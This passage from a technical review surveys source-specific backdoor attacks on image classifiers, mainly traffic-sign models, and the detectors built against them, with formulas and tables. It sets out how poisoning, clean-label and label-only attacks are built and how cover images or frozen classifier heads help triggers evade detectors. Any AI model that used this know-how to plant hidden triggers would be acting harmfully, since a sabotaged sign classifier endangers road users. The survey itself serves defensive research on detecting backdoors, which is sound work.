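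Targeting a single pair is harder than an all-to-all attack in one respect, because the attacker must leave predictions for triggered images from other classes unchanged. An all-to-all attack changes the prediction for every triggered image, so the success rates in the study by Wang and colleagues don't measure collateral damage.

The choice of classes also explains much of the low success rates. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar classes and picks a target for each group. With five targets and 0.2% poisoning, this raised the success rate from 50.7% to 73.0%, recovering more than half of the drop caused by using five targets instead of one.

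### Does the distance between two classes matter?

The program favours targets that are far from the group, because Wang and colleagues expect these to be easier. They measure distance with the internal features $f(x)$ of a separately trained network. The position of class $i$ is the average over its images $X_i$, and the distance between two classes is the length of the difference:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} f(x), \qquad d_{ij} = \lVert P_i - P_j \rVert_2.$$

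In one example, it is easier to make the network classify cats and dogs carrying the trigger as trucks than as birds. The proposed explanation is that a target class similar to the source shares features with it, and this overlap interferes with learning the backdoor.

The direct evidence for this is modest. Across all-to-all attacks with different assignments, the correlation between distance and success was 0.416, so distance accounts for about 17% of the variation in success. Wang and colleagues call the correlation not statistically significant and attribute this to the many other influences on training. That description would be odd if they used as many assignments as in their companion test of grouping, which had 200 random ones, because chance would almost never produce a correlation of 0.416 in a sample that large.

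Grouping mattered more than distance in most of their tests. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they used 20 targets and replaced one part of the program at a time with random choices. Random groups lowered the success rate by 23.8 points, and random targets by only 0.8. With 100 targets, there was nothing left to group, and random targets lowered the success rate by 7.1 points.

In the grouping result, a network had difficulty producing different outputs for classes that look alike, so a trigger should be easier to confine to stop signs than to one speed limit sign among several. This agrees with the earlier evidence that collateral damage is worst in classes that resemble the source.

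*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025), a study of networks without backdoors, suggests the opposite about distance. The attack projects patterns of infrared light, which many cameras detect but people can't see, onto traffic signs. A program tries different patterns on the existing classifier until one produces the wrong answer. The best results on simulated GTSRB images follow, with the average number of times the program had to query the classifier.

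| Change | Success rate | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits to the highest limit | 99.9% | 28 |
| Speed limits to the lowest limit | 96.1% | 128 |
| Stop sign to a chosen speed limit | 76.4% | 376 |
| Any sign to any wrong answer | 95.1% | 68 |

Changing one sign into another seems to be harder on average when the two look different, but some unlike pairs are still easy. Zimmer and colleagues think the stop sign was the hardest to change because it looks so different from a speed limit sign. But they turned a priority-road sign into several unlike signs with success rates of up to 98%, and did the same with a yield sign at rates of up to 85%. In tests with real signs and a stationary camera, all ten patterns designed to turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign worked.

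The same study has the closest available comparison between targeted and untargeted attacks on stop signs. In a separate untargeted test on 100 stop signs, the program succeeded every time, after an average of 2.4 tries. When it had to turn a stop sign into a particular speed limit, its success rate was 76.4%, so for this kind of attack, specifying the wrong class made a stop sign much harder to flip. A comparison across all signs would be misleading, because changes from one speed limit to another succeeded more often than untargeted changes to signs in general.

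The two findings about distance are compatible because the attackers control different things. An infrared attacker has to work with the decision boundaries of a network that has not been backdoored. In the earlier illustrative model, the attacker has a limited amount of light to overcome the margin $m_k$ between the correct class and the target, and that margin is large when the target is distant. An untargeted attacker can accept whichever wrong class has the smallest margin.

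A backdoor attacker changes the network instead. Training can make the trigger's push $b$ large enough to fit the mislabelled images, so a large margin need not lower the success rate. A distant target class may even help, because the network is less likely to confuse it with the source class while learning the new rule.

A distant target class could still make a source-to-target attack harder in a way that Wang and colleagues didn't measure. To overcome a large margin, the trigger has to shift the model's output strongly, which also tends to flip other classes. A distant target may therefore give a high success rate but require more cover images. *CASSOCK* averages its results over randomly chosen pairs, so they can't confirm this. An experiment would have to keep the source class fixed, vary the target, and report both the success rate and how often other classes flip for each pair.

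### Which comparison shows which difficulty

The evidence for added difficulty mostly concerns source-agnostic backdoors. For untargeted attacks, the clearest result comes from networks that have no backdoor at all.

| Possible difficulty | Compared with a source-agnostic backdoor | Compared with an untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the source class | Small on signs: above 99% without cover images and about 97% with them in *Demon in the Variant* | No like-for-like backdoor test |
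| Leaving other classes alone | Shown: 15.1% collateral damage for the standard attack on signs and 1.9% for the best variant in *CASSOCK* | Not tested |
| Keeping success high as cover images increase | Shown for faces, where success fell from 97.2% to 75.8% in the OmClic paper; no clear fall on signs | Not tested |
| Learning answers that depend on the class | Shown for many targets at once by Wang and colleagues; not shown for a single pair | Not tested |
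| Producing one chosen wrong answer | No difference, since both have a fixed target | Shown for stop signs on honest networks by Zimmer and colleagues; not shown for backdoors |

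## 2019 to 2026: searching for a backdoor one pair of classes at a time

Neural Cleanse tends to miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, but a search that uses only pictures of stop signs can find it. Because the defender doesn't know the source class, they have to repeat the search for every class.

Xiang and colleagues built a detector on this principle in the paper that introduced the term "collateral damage". The detector, which later papers call PT-RED, requires the trained model and some clean, labelled images, but no training data.

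### The smallest change that turns one class into another

For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, PT-RED looks for a perturbation $v$, a single pattern of changes to pixel values, that sends most images of $s$ to $t$. It wants the smallest pattern that does so:

$$\min_v\; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f([x+v]_c) = t\big] \ge \pi.$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of clean images of class $s$, and $d(v)$ measures the pattern's size, for example by adding up the changes to all pixels. The brackets $[\cdot]_c$ keep pixel values in their valid range, $\mathbf{1}$ counts the images classified as $t$, and $\pi$ is the required share of such images, such as 80%.

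A model without a backdoor may classify one picture of a stop sign as a speed limit after a tiny change to the picture. A single change that works on nearly all stop signs has to be much larger. But if an attacker has planted a faint trigger for this pair, the trigger itself is a small change that works on nearly all of them. Cover images don't prevent this, because the search only needs a change that works on stop signs.

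The constraint counts whole images, so it gives an algorithm no hint about which way to adjust the pattern. PT-RED therefore starts from $v = 0$ and makes repeated small adjustments that lower

$$J_{st}(v) = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} p\big(t \mid [x+v]_c\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target. It stops once the share of flipped images reaches $\pi$. The result isn't exactly the smallest possible pattern, but a pattern that grows from nothing and stops early stays fairly small.

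With $K$ classes there are $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs, and PT-RED computes $r_{st} = 1/d(v_{st})$ for each, so that a backdoored pair gives an unusually large number. To find out what is usual, it fits a Gamma distribution, a curve with a long right-hand tail, to the ordinary pairs. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attack has only one target, so at most $K-1$ pairs can belong to it. They leave out the $K-1$ largest values and correct the fit for the missing upper end. They then take the largest value of all, $r_{\max}$, and compute the chance that an honest model would produce one at least as large:

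$$p_{\max} = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)},$$

where $G(r)$ is the probability that an ordinary pair stays at or below $r$. The usual threshold is 0.05.

PT-RED corrects for classes that look alike. A model that already misreads some 30 km/h signs as 80s needs only a small pattern to misread most of them, so the pair could look backdoored. PT-RED records how the share of misread images rises as the pattern grows, uses that curve to estimate how large a pattern would have caused the existing confusion, and adds that estimate to the measured size.

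PT-RED is meant for triggers too faint to notice, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels a lot. For visible objects, Xiang and colleagues developed a companion method that also goes through every pair of classes, but measures the largest share of source images that a reconstructed pattern can cause to be misclassified as the target. They found that a trigger fixed in one corner during training became much less effective when they shifted it by a single row or column of pixels. An attacker who wants a usable sticker therefore has to vary its position in the training images, so the network learns to respond to it in many places. As a result, the defender no longer has to find the exact spot.

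### The price of 1,806 searches

A classifier for the 43 classes of GTSRB has 43 possible target classes but 1,806 ordered pairs of source and target classes. In tests by Popovic and colleagues, one search for a patch trigger on a sign classifier took about a minute on one graphics processor. At that speed, searching every target takes about 43 minutes, while searching every pair takes about 30 hours.

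More searches also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a tester flagged each pair at the 5% level, a clean model would produce about 90 false alarms. PT-RED's formula keeps the overall risk at 5% by flagging a model only if its largest value is one that an ordinary pair would exceed about once in 35,000 times. With 43 searches, the threshold would be about once in 840. A weak backdoor that stands out among 43 results can therefore be missed among 1,806. These figures, like the formula, treat the pairs as independent, although pairs that share a target are probably related.

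*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen et al., 2021) saves time by concentrating the search on promising pairs of classes. The method is adapted from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines without knowing which one pays best. Here, each pair is a machine, and each play is a little more searching. As a hypothetical example, suppose a scanner spends 10 steps on each of about 1,800 pairs, then another 1,000 on each of the best 20. This takes about 38,000 steps, compared with 1.8 million if every pair gets 1,000. The scanner could miss a backdoored pair that looks unpromising at first. To reduce this risk, bandit methods occasionally return to weak candidates.

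K-Arm did very well on models from the TrojAI programme, which was run by the US intelligence community's research agency and included backdoor-detection competitions. Trigger inversion in general performed acceptably in just over half of the rounds, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The report lists heavy computation and careful tuning among the method's drawbacks, and says it can perform poorly when several triggers share one target.

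Few of the well-known detectors were built for a single pair of classes. *UMD* (2023) compares five detectors and lists only PT-RED and K-Arm as designed for one-to-one backdoors. The other three are Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, which trains a second network to recognize backdoored models. The paper's method infers which source and target classes an attacker has linked, even when different sources have different targets. It was at least 4% more accurate than the five detectors against such mixed-target attacks on GTSRB.

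Searching by pairs can also fail, as *CASSOCK* showed by testing a pairwise version of Neural Cleanse. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), one reason is that an attacker can hide the trigger behind features of the source class, and an imprecise search then tends to recover those features instead. The paper's more precise search detected CASSOCK with 99% accuracy on PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces. Its accuracy on signs was similarly high, but only other attacks were tested there, including BadNets (98%).

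### Looking for the target without the source

Another way to save time is to drop the source class altogether. The detector in *MM-BD* (2022), usually written MMBD, needs one search per class and no clean images. For each class $t$, it looks for any input $z$, however meaningless to a person, that makes the margin as large as possible:

$$\max_z \Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k \ne t} g_k(z)\Big],$$

where $g_k(z)$ is the model's score for class $k$. Backdoor training tends to make a model overconfident about the trigger, so the target class should reach an abnormally large margin. A confined backdoor needn't escape this search, because $z$ can combine the trigger with whatever features of the source class it needs. *MM-BD* reports accurate detection with any number of source classes.

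MMBD did worse in later tests. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran it on sign classifiers with many kinds of backdoor. It detected 40% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones. It also missed all 44 models with the LOTUS backdoor, which gives one source class several triggers.

### How natural features hide a weak backdoor

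Yang, Miller and Kesidis explain a common reason for such failures in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. An ordinary class gets its margin only from its natural features, such as the red octagon of a stop sign. The target class gets its margin from both its natural features and the trigger, but another class with very distinctive features can have a margin that matches or exceeds the target's.

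In an invented example, priority-road signs have a margin of 19, stop signs 14 and yield signs 12, all from natural features. The target class, an 80 km/h limit, gets 8 from its own features and 9 from the trigger, and the total of 17 does not look unusual. If the detector could remove nine tenths of every class's natural contribution, the first three margins would fall to 1.9, 1.4 and 1.2, while the target's would still be 9.8.

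Class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO, tries to do this. Its logic is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which represents an image as a vector $y$ and gives class $k$ the score $w_k^{\top}y$. Yang, Miller and Kesidis assume that training builds the weights of a clean class from its own images, and that the target's weights also contain a poisoned image $b$:

$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i\, y_i^{(k)}, \qquad w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i\, y_i^{(t)} + \alpha b, \qquad \gamma_i \ge 0,\ \alpha > 0.$$

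In a search over all $y$ of length 1, the highest score for class $k$ is the length of $w_k$, which can be large for any class. If $y$ must also be at right angles to every training image of class $k$, then every $y$ scores exactly zero for a clean class. The target's highest score is still positive, and equals the length of the part of $\alpha b$ at right angles to all of the target's genuine images.

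The assumption is too simple. When a linear classifier mistakes an image of one class for another, the usual training rules also subtract that image from the weights of the class it was mistaken for, so clean classes would keep some score as well. The derivation shows why the method should help, but it does not guarantee a clear separation.

In a deep network, the detector has to estimate which features belong to a class. It passes ten clean images of class $t$ through the network up to the last convolutional layer and calls the resulting signals $S_a(x)$. It then learns a mask $v_t$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each signal. The rest of the network should still recognize the class from the signals that the mask keeps, and should fail with those it removes. While searching for an input $z$, the detector pays a penalty for resembling the natural features:

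$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(S_a(z),\; v_t \odot S_a(x)\big)\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of signals point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and $\odot$ multiplies each signal by its mask value. MMBD with CSO minimizes $\lambda C_t(z)$ minus the margin, with $\lambda = 400$. The same penalty can also be added to Neural Cleanse and PT-RED.

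On one hard test with small photographs, the full method found 70% of backdoors. This fell to 36% when all classes shared one mask, and to 32% without the $\max(0, \cdot)$, which keeps the search from being rewarded for pointing directly away from the natural features. Poor data had less effect, as the method found 68% with five clean images per class and 66% when 30% of the clean images were mislabelled.

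### Mixed labels as a hard test

Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested the detectors against their mixed-label attack, with equal numbers of mislabelled and cover images. They aimed for the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a success rate of about 90%. For one kind of patch trigger on CIFAR-10, that meant 50 mislabelled images and 50 cover images in a training set of 50,000.

The attack confined the trigger's effect to the source classes, though sometimes only partly. With a single source class on CIFAR-10, the cover images lowered the collateral damage rate from 54% to 25% for the patch, and from 36% to 4% for a trigger that changes one pixel. On GTSRB, Yang, Miller and Kesidis used seven source classes with one target. There, the cover images lowered the patch's collateral damage rate from 99% to 6.5% and barely changed its success rate.

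The first table gives detection results for mixed-label backdoors with one source class on CIFAR-10. Each pair of figures shows the result without CSO, then with it. A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the right target.

| Detector | Clean models passed | Patch | Faint chessboard | One pixel | Faint patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 70% | 48%, 66% | 42%, 54% | 10%, 38% | 48%, 74% |
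| PT-RED | 62%, 72% | 12%, 16% | 90%, 100% | 84%, 92% | 78%, 90% |
| MMBD | 86%, 96% | 40%, 70% | 0%, 66% | 20%, 94% | 12%, 78% |

Even without CSO, PT-RED handled the three faint triggers well, while Neural Cleanse and MMBD mostly failed on them. This is expected, since PT-RED's search needs to flip only the source class. PT-RED did badly on the patch, a kind of trigger it was not designed for. Neural Cleanse found 94% of the patch backdoors without cover images, as expected given those backdoors' high collateral damage.

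The results for traffic signs, with seven source classes, are worse:

| Detector | Clean models passed | Patch | Faint chessboard | One pixel | Faint patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 62%, 74% | 44%, 60% | 18%, 30% | 44%, 50% | 58%, 66% |
| PT-RED | 42%, 66% | 18%, 20% | 20%, 40% | 40%, 54% | 30%, 56% |
| MMBD | 76%, 86% | 40%, 58% | 10%, 44% | 38%, 68% | 68%, 92% |

CSO improved every figure. Averaged over the four triggers, MMBD's detection rate rose from 39% to about 66%, and its false alarm rate on clean models fell from 24% to 14%. Small differences are unreliable because each figure comes from five runs on ten models.

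PT-RED wrongly flagged 58% of clean sign classifiers, although its formula should keep the false-alarm rate near 5%. The number of class pairs can't fully explain this, because the same detector raised no false alarms on a set of 40 classes of photographs, which has 1,560 pairs. Signs may be harder because several speed limits differ only in their digits, so some pairs need unusually small changes even without a backdoor. The detector also had only ten images per class.

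No one has tested CSO on signs with a single source class. The seven-source attacks also used many mislabelled images, 3.2% to 8.1% of the training set. An attack with fewer would probably be harder to detect, since detectors generally did better at higher poisoning rates.

More cover images made detection harder still. For the CIFAR-10 patch with one source class, Yang, Miller and Kesidis kept the mislabelled images at 0.1% of the training set and varied the rest:

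| Cover images, share of training set | Attack success rate | Collateral damage rate | Found by MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 54.3% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 93.6% | 29.3% | 76% |
| 0.10% | 92.1% | 24.6% | 70% |
| 0.20% | 87.1% | 12.5% | 62% |
| 0.30% | 88.9% | 11.8% | 46% |

The attacker halved the detection rate and lost about three points of attack success, probably because the search then has to find the trigger and features of the source class at the same time.

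Detection rates also varied with the type of network. Against the mixed-label patch, MMBD with CSO found 36% of backdoors in VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, and 20% in a vision transformer. MMBD without CSO found none in either.

An attacker who knows about CSO might build the trigger from the target's natural features, so that the penalty suppresses the trigger along with those features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested this by blending pieces of a dog's face into other pictures, with "dog" as the target. The detector still found at least 90% of the backdoors. When the attacker controlled training and made poisoned images produce nearly the same internal signals as clean ones, it found 40%, while plain MMBD found none. Neither test confined the trigger to a source class.

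### Detectors that never open the model

Popovic and colleagues assume that the user can only feed images to the model and read its outputs. Their detector, DeBackdoor, starts with a random trigger and repeatedly changes its pattern, size, shape or position. It keeps changes that help and, early on, some that don't, so that it won't get stuck with a mediocre trigger. This method, simulated annealing, needs a score that responds to small improvements. The attack success rate doesn't, because it moves only when a whole image flips. DeBackdoor replaces it with

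$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}},$$

where $b$ is the number of test images, $\lambda$ sets how sharply the score responds, and $\delta(x)$ is the probability of the target class minus that of its strongest rival. The user therefore needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

FreeEagle detects backdoors by examining a model's internal signals, without any images. It was tested on source-to-target backdoors in sign classifiers. The table gives the share of backdoored models it found, first for source-agnostic backdoors and then for those with one source class. The false alarm rate was at most 5%.

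| Detector | Patch | Pattern blended over the image | Colour filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100%, 21% | 100%, 33% | 51%, 4% |
| FreeEagle | 99%, 89% | 99%, 76% | 100%, 84% |
| DeBackdoor | 100%, 100% | 98%, 76% | 96%, 74% |

DeBackdoor detected every one-to-one patch, the trigger most like a sticker, and about three quarters of the others. FreeEagle did better on filters, but Popovic and colleagues took most of their figures for rival methods from the FreeEagle paper. They don't report collateral damage, so it isn't clear how well the attacks confined their triggers to the source class. Neural Cleanse did very badly, which suggests that the triggers were at least partly confined.

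To catch a trigger that depends on the class, DeBackdoor fills its test set with images of one class at a time, so it again needs the 1,806 searches. It also needs a template for each general type of trigger, and Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which needs one for each kind of threat. DeBackdoor searches separately for patches, blends and warps, so it may miss a new kind of trigger until someone adds a template.

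### Random numbers in place of images

Yu and colleagues designed their detector, HTell, to be very fast. It feeds random numbers straight into a network's head, the final part that turns internal signals into class scores, and checks whether one class receives an abnormal share of the probability. The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the region of signals that the head assigns to the target class. On sign classifiers, HTell found 99.3% of backdoors with 1.7% false alarms, taking about 13 milliseconds per model.

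These were mostly source-agnostic backdoors. Yu and colleagues also tested all-to-all attacks, but no ordinary backdoor with one source and one target. The closest case is LOTUS, where HTell found 43 of 44 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2 of 44 clean ones. Yu and colleagues used LOTUS's default settings but don't report how often the triggers also worked on images from outside their source class.

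That result is better than one might expect, because TaCT made poisoned stop signs look like genuine speed limits by the last hidden layer, so training should change the head little. An attacker who controls training can also keep the head unchanged by training a clean model first, then freezing its head while planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. Against this attack, HTell found only 5% of backdoored sign classifiers. Feeding the random numbers into the network one block earlier raised that to 89%. HTell also needs calibration for each kind of network, for which Yu and colleagues trained 570 example models.

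### Which attacks researchers test

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. The most common test attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, and 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 58% of the papers covered attackers who adapt to the defence. The review distinguishes source-specific from source-agnostic attacks but gives no figure for how often defences are tested against the source-specific kind.

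A good score on BadNets can therefore say very little about a confined trigger, as the results for Neural Cleanse on sign classifiers show.

### What a buyer of a sign classifier can check

A buyer who has the weights can run MMBD with CSO, which needs about 430 clean photographs for 43 kinds of sign. An alarm would need careful follow-up. If one sign classifier in a hundred had a mixed-label backdoor, testing 10,000 models at the average rates above would produce about 66 correct alarms and 1,386 false ones, so only one alarm in 22 would be real. A model that raises no alarm may still have a backdoor, since the detector missed about a third of them.

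If the buyer can only query the model, DeBackdoor is the best-tested choice for a patch trigger. The buyer can cut the 30 hours to about three and a half by checking only five safety-critical signs against all 42 possible wrong answers, which takes 210 searches. If the supplier returns only the name of the sign, without probabilities, DeBackdoor can't compute its score.

The training data are the most useful thing for a buyer to have. SCAn can search them for poisoned classes, although it misses many small attacks. The buyer can also train a model on the data and run every other check on that model.

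## 2019 to 2026: attackers who can change only the images or only the labels

Most of the attacks described so far need training images with the wrong label, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the image and the label together can see the mistake, even without knowing anything about backdoors. In *CASSOCK*'s attack on GTSRB, an average target class would contain about 46 mislabelled images among 958. A checker who looked at 60 of the 958 at random would find at least one with probability

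$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{46}{958}\right)^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

Doing this for all 43 classes means looking at about 2,600 pictures, which is tedious but feasible. The 800 mislabelled images that Tang and colleagues used would make up nearly half of an average class.

*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) says human reviewers can easily remove mislabelled images, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) still describes the mismatch between image and label as the weakness of attacks that use them. This weakness led researchers to clean-label poisoning, in which every altered image keeps a label that looks correct. It suits an attacker who posts pictures online but can't control how the victim labels them. Others studied the opposite case, a crowd worker who supplies labels but can't change the images. The main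 experiments on both kinds of attack used photographs of objects, animals and faces, not traffic signs.

### Poison that looks like the target class

The simplest clean-label attack puts the sticker on speed limit signs without changing their labels. It tends to be weak because the network can recognize these signs without relying on the sticker. According to *Domain Watermark* (2023), the first published clean-label attack therefore distorted the target-class images slightly before adding the trigger. This kind of poisoning doesn't use stop signs, so it doesn't tie the sticker to one source class.

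Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, found a way to involve the source class. They alter a picture of the target class very slightly, so that a network's internal signals for it resemble those for a source image with the trigger. In the stop-sign example, a person would see an ordinary speed limit sign, while the network would register something like a stop sign with a sticker. If $t$ is the target picture, $\tilde{s}$ the triggered source picture and $f$ the network's signals, the poisoned picture $z$ minimizes

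$$\lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert^2,$$

with no pixel of $z$ differing from $t$ by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Training on $z$ with its correct label teaches the network to give that label to triggered source images as well. The trigger itself never appears in the training data.

The main test used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, the victim took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer to tell the two classes apart, using 800 images of each class plus 100 poisoned ones, about 6% of the total. A trigger covering less than 2% of the picture lowered accuracy on source images to 43.7%. With only two classes, every misclassified source image is labeled as the target, so the attack success rate was 56.3%, with a reported spread of 15 points between pairs. Ten pairs of dog breeds gave a similar average, 58.1%, so similarity between the classes made little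 difference here.

Saha and colleagues ran a relabelling attack on the same pairs for comparison. These are the success rates:

| Poisoned images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, visible trigger | 44.5% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden Trigger | 39.5% | 56.3% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The attack that keeps the labels correct did about as well as the relabelling attack in this test, partly because the set-up weakened relabelling. The victim retrained only the last layer, so the network could not develop new signals for the sticker, which relabelling normally exploits. Relabelling usually does better. On GTSRB, 200 relabelled images had flipped 99.6% of the source class.

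Hidden Trigger did much worse in later tests. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt its CIFAR-10 experiment and averaged 100 trials. They measured 69% success, compared with about 82% in the original paper, and as little as 18% when the victim used ResNet-18, a more common network. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) let the victim train a network from scratch, and average success was 4%. The attack matches one network's signals, which change when the victim also trains the earlier layers. Saha and colleagues had already seen a smaller drop, from about 50% to 35%, when they retrained three layers instead of one.

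In the original Hidden Trigger results, ten hand-picked pairs of classes averaged 57.2%, less than one percentage point above the random pairs. These results don't support Souri and colleagues' further claim that the attack works only on hand-picked pairs.

### An attack that survives training from scratch

Sleeper Agent imitates the effect of mislabelled images on training. At each training step, every image pushes the network's parameters in some direction. The attacker looks for small changes to target-class images that make their combined push match the direction of the push from stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". If this works, the victim's network ends up with roughly the parameters that relabelling would have produced, although every label is correct. The attacker has to compute the changes in advance on a substitute network.

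On CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen pairs of classes, Souri and colleagues reached a success rate of 85.3% by altering 500 images (1% of the training set). The rate was 72.5% with 250 images and 24.7% with 50. On ImageNet, they reached 44% by altering 0.05% of the images. Yang, Miller and Kesidis flipped 92.2% of their source class on CIFAR-10 with only 50 relabelled images and no cover images. The triggers differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an attacker who keeps the labels correct must alter many more images when the victim trains from scratch.

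These averages hide a lot of variation. In one set of 24 runs, each with a randomly drawn pair and a new random trigger, the mean success rate was 82.1% and its standard error 5.8 points. That implies a standard deviation between runs of about

$$5.8 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 28 \text{ points}.$$

Success can't exceed 100%, so with a mean of 82% and that much spread, many runs probably worked almost perfectly and a few largely failed. Souri and colleagues report the same pattern in their main experiment, where most runs passed 95%. They suggest that some classes contain large objects that dominate the picture even with the trigger on it. An attacker who wants stop signs read as speed limits can't switch to an easier pair of classes, as someone who only wants to demonstrate a backdoor could.

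The attack also weakens when the attacker knows less. Poison prepared on one network succeeded only about 30% of the time on a different one, though preparing it on several networks at once raised the average to 54%. Halving the permitted change to each pixel also lowered the success rate, from 85% to 37%.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the backdoored classes. Activation Clustering reduced the success rate to 15%, but the retrained model's ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 72% because the method threw out many good images. As in the 2017 stop-sign study, the tests of single-source attacks measured the trigger only on the source class, so the collateral damage rates of Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent are unknown.

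### Sunglasses, fake beards and tennis balls

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), later revised as *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, did measure it. The study used real objects as triggers in ordinary photographs, though not on signs seen from a moving car. The researchers took 21,238 pictures of ten volunteers, with and without seven accessories, and 2,000 pictures of cats, most of them with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The victim fine-tuned a pretrained network whose architecture the attacker knew. The attacker also had photographs of the source person wearing the accessory, but altered only pictures of the target person.

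The Sleeper Agent method worked best. When the attacker altered 10% of the target person's pictures, the network misidentified people in sunglasses 97.8% to 100% of the time across five random pairs. With changes half as large, the success rates for the same pairs ranged from 0% to 98%. In the pair at 98%, though, the network confused the two people in about a quarter of the sunglasses pictures even without any poison. Dao and colleagues suspect this was because the target person's own glasses looked similar.

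For cats with a tennis ball, no pair had a success rate above 37%, possibly because a ball hides less of what identifies a cat than sunglasses hide of a face. Success also depends on the combination of object and pair, in ways that are hard to predict. A sticker on the face succeeded 65% of the time for one pair and never for another, while a face mask succeeded 59% and 94% of the time for the same two pairs.

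Unintended activations came in two forms:

| Trigger | Source person read as target | Other people wearing it read as target | Source person with a lookalike object read as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard, original attack | 98.7% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| Fake beard, with repel term | 98.7% | 3.9% | 49.7% |
| Sunglasses, original attack | 97.5% | 13.9% | 0.7% |
| Sunglasses, with repel term | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

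The repel term penalizes poison that would also push images of other people wearing the object towards the target class. It serves the same purpose as cover images without putting the trigger into the training set, and it didn't lower the success rate. However, the attacker needs photographs of the other people wearing the object, which may be hard to get. The term also didn't stop lookalike objects from activating the backdoor, and something resembling the fake beard did so about half the time.

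Even without the repel term, collateral damage was far below the 50% or so that ordinary relabelling caused on GTSRB. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one experiment suggests a plausible reason. Dao and colleagues gave poisoned pictures of the target person the source person's label, removed every real picture of the source person and trained a new network. The new network recognized 75% of the source person's real photographs and mistook none of 200 celebrities for that person. The poison evidently carried features of the source person that humans can't see, as well as features of the trigger. This experiment used much larger pixel changes than the attacks in the table, so the effect may be weaker in those attacks.

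SCAn, which had detected TaCT well, removed none of the poisoned images in the one pair tested. An older method, spectral signatures, looks for images that stand out along the direction in which a class varies most. It removed 97% of the poisoned images and reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to zero, but it also removed a fifth of the clean images.

### Changing nothing but the labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that wrong labels alone can teach a network to respond to a trigger that appears in none of its training images. The attack, FLIP, first trains a network on ordinary poisoned data, in which trucks with a trigger are labelled "deer", and records how its parameters change. It then searches for wrong labels on clean images that would change the parameters in nearly the same way. Sleeper Agent uses the same principle but alters pixels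 instead of labels.

Flipping 1,000 labels, or 2% of CIFAR-10, made the network classify 99.4% of trucks with a faint wave pattern as deer, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 92.4% to 90.7%. A trigger of three altered pixels succeeded only 21% of the time. Success also depended on how much of the training data the attacker could see and label. With the same number of flips, an attacker with access to 40% of the images reached 62.5%, and one with access to 20% reached 15.7%. A lone crowd worker would usually see less than that, so the attack better suits colluding workers or a labelling company.

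Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer. Relabelling 1,000 trucks flipped 16% of triggered trucks to deer, and relabelling 5,000 flipped 95%. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 trucks in its training set, so the second network had no correctly labelled trucks to learn from. Its overall accuracy dropped by about nine points, roughly what one would expect if it misclassified every truck, with or without a trigger, so the relabelling had broken the whole class rather than created a backdoor.

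FLIP may do some of the same damage. At 1,500 flips, overall accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with clean labels. If the whole loss came from trucks, accuracy on plain trucks would have fallen by 25 points, and a user who tested each class separately would notice.

A human checker could spot a truck labelled "deer" as easily as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The attack goes undetected because crowdsourced labels contain many honest mistakes and few buyers check every label.

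### Auditing the labels

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam counted which labels FLIP changes. Of 1,500 flips meant to turn trucks into deer, 1,297 changed the labels of truck images and 1,209 assigned the label "deer". The 203 flips outside the truck class occurred because FLIP ranks every image in the dataset and makes the most useful changes regardless of class. A defence therefore can't assume that all the poisoned images come from one class or carry the same wrong label, even when the backdoor has a single source and a single target.

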